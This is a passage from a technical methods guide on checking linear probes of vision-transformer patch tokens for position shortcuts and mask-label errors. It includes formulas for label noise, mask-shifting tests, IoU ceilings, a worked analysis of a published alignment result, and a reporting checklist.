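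If discarding two thirds of the data would leave too little, the researcher can keep the probe as it is, compute the AUC across images separately at each grid position, and average the results. If each position adds a fixed vector to its tokens, it shifts all of a linear probe's scores there by the same amount, so it can't change their order.

Patches matched by position still come from different kinds of photograph. A background patch in the middle of the grid comes from an image with no object there, perhaps a landscape, and its token may encode the type of scene. Taking background patches only from images that contain the same class of object elsewhere reduces this difference, but it makes central background patches harder to find, especially in ImageNet.

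### Moving the object or the test region

Shifted crops show whether a probe's prediction depends on position. The researcher encodes the same photograph several times, moving the crop by a whole number of patches each time. Every patch that stays in view keeps its pixels and its coverage but gets a new grid position. Resizing the image to 256 pixels and cropping to 224 leaves only 32 pixels for shifting, or two 16-pixel patches, so moving a central object to the edge requires a larger image.

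If the probe's score drops as the object moves outward, the probe may be relying on position, or the encoder may represent off-centre objects less well. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports that CLIP's embedding of the whole image under-represents objects away from the centre, but it doesn't show that the patch tokens do too. Fatima and colleagues erased the original object from each image, then pasted an object into the centre or top right corner. A ViT-B classifier recognised 44.8% of the small objects (56 pixels wide) in the centre and 39.4% in the corner. For objects 112 pixels wide, the figures were 71.3% and 70.5%. Position mattered less than size, but a probe on such an encoder could still lose a few points at the edge without using position as a shortcut.

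Shifting the crop also changes the background around the object, and this change can affect every token through attention. Repeating the test with crops that move the object sideways, but keep it at a similar distance from the centre, gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary because of the background.

Another option is to train the probe on some positions and test it on others. A left-right split doesn't prevent the probe from using position, because a probe trained on the left half can learn that patches closer to the centre are more often object patches, and this rule works equally well on the right half. Relying on position is harder when the probe is trained on the outer patches and tested on the middle, but the share of object patches then rises from 8% to 56% in the example. AUC is then a better measure than accuracy, because the cut-off learned on the outer patches won't suit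 the middle.

Even so, the probe may be able to use position in places it wasn't trained on. In Pawlowsky and colleagues' tests, withholding whole regions of the image made little difference to how well the regression predicted coordinates. A pattern learned in one region can continue smoothly into another. A good score on held-out positions therefore shows that the probe works there, but doesn't prove that it relies only on content.

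### Removing position from the tokens

The remaining control removes position from the tokens before the probe is trained. The simplest method uses the three-part split and subtracts $p_s$ from every token. The researcher should estimate the averages from the training images only.

Probes failed to find position in the content part, but this is limited evidence that the position information is gone. After the subtraction, the average token is the same at every position. On the images that supplied the averages, a linear classifier therefore minimizes the usual loss by giving every position the same probability. A nonlinear probe might still find position, for instance if tokens vary more at the edge than in the middle.

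Subtracting the average can also remove too much. If the central patch shows an object in most images, the average central token contains some object information, and $p_s$ contains it as well. *INSID3* avoids this by estimating position from an image of random noise, which has no objects. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses the same method and gives the formula. It finds the main directions in which the noise image's tokens vary, stores them as the columns of a matrix $B$, and replaces each set of tokens $F$ with

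$$\tilde F = F\left(I - BB^\top\right)$$

before rescaling every token to the same length. *INSID3* reports that DINOv3's tokens were no worse at matching corresponding points on objects in different photographs after the removal. The method assumes that position takes the same form in photographs as in noise, and the researcher has to choose how many directions to remove. Too few leave position behind, and too many may take content with them.

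Zeroing the most obviously positional entries does very little. When Pawlowsky and colleagues set the four strongest ones in DINOv2 to zero, $R^2$ on the microscope images fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. They had more success retraining the encoder with a different encoding, called ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts the distance $\delta_{ij}$ between two patches from their attention score:

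$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - \delta_{ij}\right)$$

In their version, distances wrap around, so the left edge of the image counts as next to the right edge and no patch lies at a border. They trained the modified network to reproduce the original tokens, with the four positional entries set to zero. $R^2$ fell to −0.06 on the microscope images and 0.26 on textures, some of which have real differences between their two sides.

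Changing or removing the positional encoding hardly hurt segmentation. On ADE20K, linear probes on the original DINOv2, the ALiBi version and a version with no positional encoding reached overlap scores between 0.235 and 0.240. This suggests that the original probe gained little from position on that benchmark, although the training was short and all three scores were low. The ALiBi version does worse on large objects, where its tokens follow local colour and texture more than the object as a whole. It is also a different encoder, so results obtained with it may not apply to the original DINOv2.

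Removing position partway through the network can also fail. Mannes and colleagues isolated about 20 features that carry position in each absolute encoder and set them to zero at block 2. When they kept what their method of isolating features had not captured, a probe could still identify the exact position in 57% to 93% of cases. In rotary encoders, they switched off the rotations in the first six blocks and restored them afterwards, and the later blocks rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. Whatever the method, the researcher should train a new position probe on exactly the tokens that the object probe will read.

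### When position is legitimate evidence

A reasonable objection to all these controls is that position can be real evidence of a patch's class. A plain blue patch near the top of an outdoor photograph probably shows sky, while the same blue near the bottom may be a swimming pool. People use position this way, so it seems odd to penalise an encoder or a probe for doing the same.

Encoders depend on patch position. When Mannes and colleagues swapped position features between patches of the same image, without changing the pixels, the ImageNet accuracy of three encoders with absolute position encodings fell by 24 to 31 points more than when they swapped the features with those at the same position in another image. This dependence seems to come more from training than from what the task requires. In *Positional Label for Self-Supervised Vision Transformer*, Zhang and Gong (2022) trained a ViT-B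 without positional encoding, and it reached 76.3% on ImageNet, compared with 77.9% for a ViT-B with it.

Whether a probe should use position depends on the claim. For a probe that sees a token $z$ at position $s$, the odds of an object patch are

$$\frac{P(\text{object} \mid z, s)}{P(\text{background} \mid z, s)} = \frac{P(\text{object} \mid s)}{P(\text{background} \mid s)} \times \frac{P(z \mid \text{object}, s)}{P(z \mid \text{background}, s)}$$

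The first factor on the right comes from the dataset and is the same for every encoder. The second is the evidence the token adds once the position is known. In the original example, the first factor is 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the centre and 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, elsewhere. Suppose a token is three times as likely to come from an object patch as from a background patch at the same position. The probability of an object is then 79% in the centre and 21% elsewhere, so the probe predicts "object" in the centre and "background" elsewhere, even though the token provides equally strong evidence in both cases.

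For someone segmenting similar photographs, both answers are the best available, and removing position would make the tool worse. Pawlowsky and colleagues likewise mention layered materials and fixed experimental setups as cases where position is useful. But if the claim is that a token stores whether its patch shows an object, only the second factor counts, and the researcher needs matched positions or an AUC computed within each position.

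A good score on centred photographs also doesn't show that the probe will work on other kinds of images, because the first factor changes with the dataset. Pawlowsky and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained classifiers to segment microscope images of battery materials from a few hand-drawn labels. With DINOv2's tokens, the classifiers missed some of the materials in the centre or at the bottom of the image, while the ALiBi versions gave much more even results.

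## Testing whether a result depends on the labels

Matching size and position removes shortcuts from the data, but some labels can still be wrong, and usually nobody knows which ones. Researchers can still calculate how much a given amount of label error changes a result, then run a few quick tests to see whether the result matches the calculation.

### How wrong labels shrink a difference

Suppose that a score, such as a probe's output, averages $\mu_1$ on patches that behave as object patches and $\mu_0$ on patches that behave as background. A fraction $a$ of the patches labelled "object" behave as background, and a fraction $b$ of those labelled "background" behave as object. The averages that the researcher measures are then mixtures:

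$$m_1 = (1-a)\,\mu_1 + a\,\mu_0, \qquad m_0 = b\,\mu_1 + (1-b)\,\mu_0$$

Subtracting gives

$$m_1 - m_0 = (1-a-b)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Label errors therefore shrink the difference, but they can't reverse its sign unless $a+b$ exceeds 1. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) use the same identity in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* to check whether a classifier treats two groups of people alike when some of the group labels are wrong. They point out that the group labels carry no information when $a+b=1$.

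The AUC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, which follows from a relation in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019):

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-a-b)\left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Under the any-pixel rule, the square object three patches wide has 16 labelled patches, of which about 8.6 are more than half object. If the other 7.4 behave as background, $a$ is 7.4/16, or 0.46, and $b$ is 0 because no patch labelled background contains any of the object. The measured difference is then 54% of the true one, and a true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as about 0.72.

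The calculation assumes that every patch behaves entirely as object or entirely as background, and that mislabelled patches are typical of their true group. Boundary patches probably violate both assumptions, since a patch that is 40% dog is likely to score between object and background patches. If the score rises in proportion to coverage, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $\bar c_1 - \bar c_0$, the gap in average coverage between the two labelled groups. For the square, this factor is 9/16, or 0.56, so the loss is about the same.

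Both $a$ and $b$ are shares of the labelled groups, as in *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), not the chance that a patch receives the wrong label. Suppose an object covers exactly 3 by 3 patches, and a slightly too wide mask causes 9 of the 187 background patches to be labelled as object. Only about 5% of the background patches have the wrong label, but they make up half of the object group, so $a$ is 0.5 and the difference shrinks by half.

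A researcher can estimate $a$ and $b$ by checking a few hundred patches of each group by hand, then divide the measured difference by $1-a-b$. The division also enlarges the statistical error, by a factor of 1.9 when $a$ is 0.46. It corrects only the scoring of a fixed probe, not any errors the probe may have learned from training on wrong labels.

### Changing the threshold

If the code has stored every patch's coverage, repeating the analysis at other thresholds takes almost no extra work. The researcher scores the same trained probe against labels from the any-pixel rule, thresholds such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the full-coverage rule.

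The table shows the expected results for the three-patch-wide square in a 14 by 14 grid, under three assumptions about the tokens of boundary patches. Each figure is the measured difference between object and background divided by the true difference. Patches that fail the labeling rule count as background.

| Boundary tokens behave | Any pixel | More than half | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
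| In proportion to coverage | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| As object only if more than half covered | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Always as object | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

A difference that grows steeply as the rule gets stricter suggests that boundary tokens contain less information about the object than core tokens do. If the difference stays flat or falls slightly, attention may already have spread information about the object to the boundary tokens. The choice of rule then matters little for the result.

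Accuracy is a bad measure for this test because the share of background patches changes with the rule. On the square, a classifier that labels every patch as background is 92% accurate under the any-pixel rule and 98% accurate under the full-coverage rule. The objects also have to be the same under every rule. Strict rules leave small objects without any patches, so the comparison should include only objects with at least one fully covered patch.

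Retraining the probe at every threshold is a more practical test, because it shows whether someone who had picked another rule would have reached the same conclusion. Whether or not the probe is retrained, the researcher should choose the main threshold before seeing the results, to avoid using the sweep to find the best score.

### Plotting the score against coverage and distance

A threshold sweep still groups many patches together, so the researcher also sorts the test patches into coverage bins, say 0, up to 0.1, up to 0.2 and so on to 1, and plots the probe's average output in each. If the output jumps near the training threshold, the probe has learned something close to the labeling rule. If it rises smoothly, the probe responds to the amount of object in the patch, and the labels near the threshold are close to arbitrary.

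Patches with zero coverage need a second plot, showing the probe's average output against distance from the mask. The distance is the number of times the mask has to grow by one patch before it reaches a given patch. Negative distances can count steps inward from the mask's edge. If the average output is 0.6 at distance 1 and 0.1 from distance 2 onwards, either the mask is too tight or object information has leaked into the neighbouring tokens.

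Making the same plot for the tokens before the first layer helps separate these explanations, because each of these tokens depends only on its own patch. If a bump at distance 1 already appears there, it can't come from attention. It may still come from the surroundings, since patches next to a dog tend to show lawn and those further away may show sky.

Plotting the probe's output separately for each of the object's four sides reveals a misaligned mask. If the mask sits too far to the left, the output is high just outside its right edge and low just inside its left edge. Only large objects have patches deep inside the mask, so it is best to draw separate curves for different object sizes.

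### Shifted and swapped masks

Shifting the masks tests how closely a result depends on the object's position. The researcher shifts every mask by one, two and three whole patches in each direction, recomputes the labels and scores the same probe again. Retraining would spoil the test, because attention might let a new probe learn "one patch to the right of a dog".

The label-error formula predicts how fast the score should fall as the labels are shifted. For an object that exactly covers 3 by 3 patches of a 14 by 14 grid, well away from the border, shifting the labels sideways by one patch leaves 65% of the difference between the object and background groups. A shift of two patches leaves 30%, and a shift of three leaves −5%, because the whole object is then in the background group. An AUC of 0.90 should therefore drop to about 0.76 after a one-patch shift. If it drops only to 0.85, the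 probe is responding to something broader than the object under each patch, such as leaked information or a central position.

Shifting the masks by a few pixels before computing coverage tests whether they are aligned with the images. Averaged over many images, the score should be highest with no shift. If it is highest when the masks move 4 pixels left and 3 up, the code probably cropped the image but not the mask.

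A harsher test gives each image another image's mask. The labels keep their typical positions, patch counts and outlines, but they are no longer related to what the image shows. The researcher trains a new probe on the swapped labels and scores it on test images whose masks were also swapped. An AUC clearly above 0.5 shows how well the probe can predict the labels from position information in the tokens. In the earlier example with centred objects, the AUC could reach the coordinate-only baseline's 0.78, or less if position is hard to read from the tokens.

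Swapping only the test masks and keeping the old probe gives a different score. In that example, even a perfect probe would score about 0.64, because its correct predictions overlap with other images' masks in the middle of the grid. This score isn't comparable with 0.78, so a paper has to state which version of the test it uses.

When masks are swapped between images, no image should receive its own mask or that of a near-duplicate. Each image also needs the same shape as the one its new mask comes from, so that padding falls in the same place. Swapping only between images of the same class keeps the object positions and sizes typical of that class, so it is the better choice for a probe that predicts classes.

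### What the mask alone gives away

Some probes classify a whole object from the average of the tokens its mask selects. The count-only baseline measures how well a classifier can do from the number of patches alone, but the mask's shape and position can also indicate the class. For example, a standing giraffe might cover an area 2 patches wide and 6 high, and a cow an area 4 wide and 3 high. Both cover 12 patches, so the count-only classifier can only guess between them, while a classifier given the mask could separate them perfectly.

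This baseline predicts the object's class from the binary patch mask alone, a 14 by 14 grid of 196 zeros and ones. Logistic regression or a small network is enough, and it uses the same training and test images as the probe.

An average of an object's tokens can carry information about its shape if the tokens store position. If some entries of each token store its row and column, their average gives the object's centre. Entries that vary with distance from the middle of the image, like those Pawlowsky and colleagues found in DINOv2, also give some information about the object's extent. So if a probe scores 80% and a classifier given only the mask scores 78%, the probe's result is weak evidence that the tokens store the class. If the mask-only classifier scores near chance, outline and position can't explain the probe's result.

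### The best score that patches allow

Researchers often enlarge patch predictions to the size of the image and compare them with the pixel mask. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the mask divided by the total area they cover together. Even perfect patch labels score below 1, because each label marks a whole patch as object or background, even where the object's edge crosses it.

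The ceiling on the score can be measured without running the encoder, by converting the true masks to patch labels, enlarging those to full size and scoring them against the original masks. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) did this for PASCAL VOC by shrinking the masks and enlarging them again. The best possible mean IoU over classes was 96.4% when the masks shrank by a factor of 8, 92.8% at 16 and 86.1% at 32. Networks of the time scored far below those limits, so the paper concluded that their scores were limited by recognition rather than resolution.

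The IoU ceiling is much lower for small objects. Pooled over all positions, the square three patches wide reaches an IoU of 0.72 under the more-than-half rule, 0.56 under the any-pixel rule and 0.44 under the full-coverage rule. A square ten patches wide reaches 0.91 under the more-than-half rule. Under that rule, a probe with an IoU of 0.65 on objects three patches wide has little left to gain, but the same score on large objects would be poor.

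The more-than-half rule gives the best pixel accuracy but not quite the best IoU. Adding a patch with coverage $c$ to the prediction raises an IoU of $J$ whenever $c/(1-c) > J$, so the best threshold is

$$t = \frac{J}{1+J}$$

where $J$ is the best achievable IoU. For the smaller square this gives a threshold of 0.42 and a ceiling of 0.73 instead of 0.72. Software that interpolates between neighbouring patches can exceed the ceiling, because it can place an edge inside a patch.

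### A worked case

*The Explainability Illusion*, by Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, shows how much these issues can matter for a published result, because its conclusions depend on comparing object patches with background patches, as labeled by the more-than-half rule.

The paper trains no probe. For image classifiers, it applies the classification head to every patch token and takes the score of the image's true class. For CLIP and similar models, the score is the token's similarity to the text "a photo of a" plus the class name. In each image, the paper averages these scores over the object patches ($S_{\text{obj}}$) and over the background patches ($S_{\text{bg}}$). An encoder's result, $A$, is the share of images in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ is higher than $S_{\text{bg}}$.

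An encoder counts as "aligned" if $A$ is at least 66.7%, "inverted" if it is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between. The images come from *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, which has about 100,000 of them. These are some of the results:

| Encoder | Images in which object patches score higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| DINOv2, giant | 75.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% |
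| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |

Nineteen of the 25 classifiers are aligned and four are inverted. Every model trained to match images with text is inverted.

Bad masks are not a plausible explanation for CLIP's 2.0%. By the label-error formula, they would have to push $a+b$ above 1 in almost every image, making the labels worse than random. The same masks gave 98.4% for ViT-B/16, whose patches have the same width.

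Inversion also appears where the masks are exact. The paper reports on small ViTs trained on artificial images, each with an 8 by 8 pixel object in a field of noise. Some of the models ended up aligned and others inverted, and in a few cases an aligned model and an inverted one had the same training setup except for the random seed.

A proof for a one-layer model shows how this can happen. A patch token $n$ in that model holds its own evidence for class $i$, written $e^{\psi_{i,n}}$, and attention adds $\alpha v_i$, where $v_i$ is the evidence summed over all patches. The classification head divides by $\alpha$, so the patch's score is

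$$S_{i,n} = \log\left(\frac{e^{\psi_{i,n}}}{\alpha} + v_i\right) + \beta_i$$

with $\beta_i$ a constant for the class. If $\alpha$ is positive, the patch with the most evidence scores highest. If $\alpha$ is −1 or lower, it scores lowest. The class token has no evidence of its own, so its score is $\log v_i + \beta_i$ whatever $\alpha$ is, and the model gives the same answers either way. A low $A$ is therefore no sign that something went wrong with the labels.

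DINOv2-L/14 is a harder case. Moderate label error can change $A$ when an image has only a few object patches and the mislabelled ones aren't typical. The formula multiplies the difference in each image by a positive number, so it doesn't predict this change for any encoder. Suppose an object has nine patches under the more-than-half rule. The average score is 2.0 for the four fully covered patches, 1.4 for the five boundary patches, and 1.7 for the background. The object average is 1.67, below the background's, so the image counts against alignment. Under the full-coverage rule, with boundary patches ignored, the object average is 2.0 and the image counts in favour.

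If label errors reverse the comparison in a fraction $f$ of images, regardless of its true direction, then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A_{\text{true}}(1-f) + (1-A_{\text{true}})\,f$$

This pulls $A$ towards 50%. ViT-B/16's measured 98.4% is possible only if $f$ is at most 1.6%, so the labels can hardly have affected its result. For DINOv2-L/14, an $f$ of about 10% would lower a true 66.7% to the measured 63.5%. Its $f$ could well be higher than ViT-B/16's, because an image is easier to reverse when the gap between object and background is small.

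With 100,000 images, the statistical error on DINOv2-L/14's 63.5% is only about 0.15 points, so chance doesn't explain the 3.2-point gap to the cut-off, but choices in the analysis might. The paper's appendix tests several of these choices, though not other coverage rules. Using a different classification head moved DINOv2-L/14 from 63.5% to 65.0% and the giant model from 75.6% to 70.5%. Reading the last layer instead of the one before it moved CLIP-B/16 from 2.0% to 14.3%. No encoder changed category in these tests, but if changing the coverage rule caused shifts of this size, DINOv2-L/14 could cross the cut-off.

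In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, images of animals also fall in the unexplainable range while other images are aligned, so the average $A$ depends on how many animal images the dataset contains. The more-than-half rule tends to drop animals' thin legs and tails, so a threshold sweep should report the two groups separately. The category assigned to DINOv2-L/14 matters little, though, because an encoder at 63.5% behaves almost like one at 67%, and the paper's main claim, that alignment varies between encoders, doesn't depend on that category.

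PartImageNet++ outlines parts, such as a head or a wheel, so labelling object patches requires merging the part masks into an object mask. The appendix doesn't describe how this is done, and any gap between annotated parts would count as background. The paper's supplementary code computes $S_{\text{obj}}$, $S_{\text{bg}}$ and $A$, so other researchers can look up the merging rule there and rerun the comparison with a different one.

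### Control tasks

Research on language models has its own standard check for probes, from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worried that a probe with high accuracy might have learned the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the vectors. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags.

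The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. The results on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were as follows:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

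The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4).

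*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks are unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

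Image patches have no vocabulary, and the same patch almost never occurs twice, so random labels must be assigned by something else that repeats, most obviously grid position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two position-based controls for hidden states along a language model's chain of reasoning. One gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The probes' average AUC was 0.28 higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones for one model and 0.26 higher for the other, so their performance depended on more than position.

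Both controls can also be used with patches. If each grid position has one random label in every image, high accuracy shows that the probe can identify positions from the tokens, but not that doing so helps it predict the real labels. Shuffling labels between images separately at each position has much the same effect as swapping masks, except that it also breaks up the outlines.

But control tasks test the probe, not the masks. If every mask is one patch too wide in both training and test images, accuracy stays high on the real task and low on random labels, so selectivity is still high. Control tasks can also fail to reveal a second dog missing from the mask, a crop applied to the image but not the mask, or an unsuitable threshold. Only checks that change the masks or compare them with the image can find these errors.

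### What a paper has to report

To rebuild a set of patch labels, another researcher needs the following:

- **Images and masks.** The dataset and its version, the image identifiers, the training and test split, and whether people or a model drew the masks. Any corrections belong here, as does the way part masks became object masks.
- **Objects.** Which classes count, the minimum size and the grid on which it applies, and what happens to other objects of the same class, crowds, overlapping masks and unlabelled pixels.
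- **Preprocessing.** The input size, the resizing method for the image and for the mask, the crop's position, and the amount of padding on each side.
- **Tokens.** The exact encoder checkpoint, the layer, whether the token comes before or after the final normalisation, which extra tokens the code removes, and how many input pixels each remaining token covers after any merging or tiling.
- **Coverage rule.** A formula or a line of code, including the denominator, the treatment of exact ties, and whether patches that fail the rule become background or ignored patches.
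- **Boundaries.** Any ignored band of coverage, and any shrinking or widening, in patches.
- **Sampling.** How many object, background and ignored patches remain, how many objects have no patch at all, and whether patches, objects or images carry equal weight.

Publishing each patch's coverage settles most of these points and lets anyone apply a different threshold without the original masks. A 16 by 16 pixel patch has 257 possible coverages, so two bytes per patch are enough. For 100,000 images on a 14 by 14 grid, the file is about 39 megabytes.
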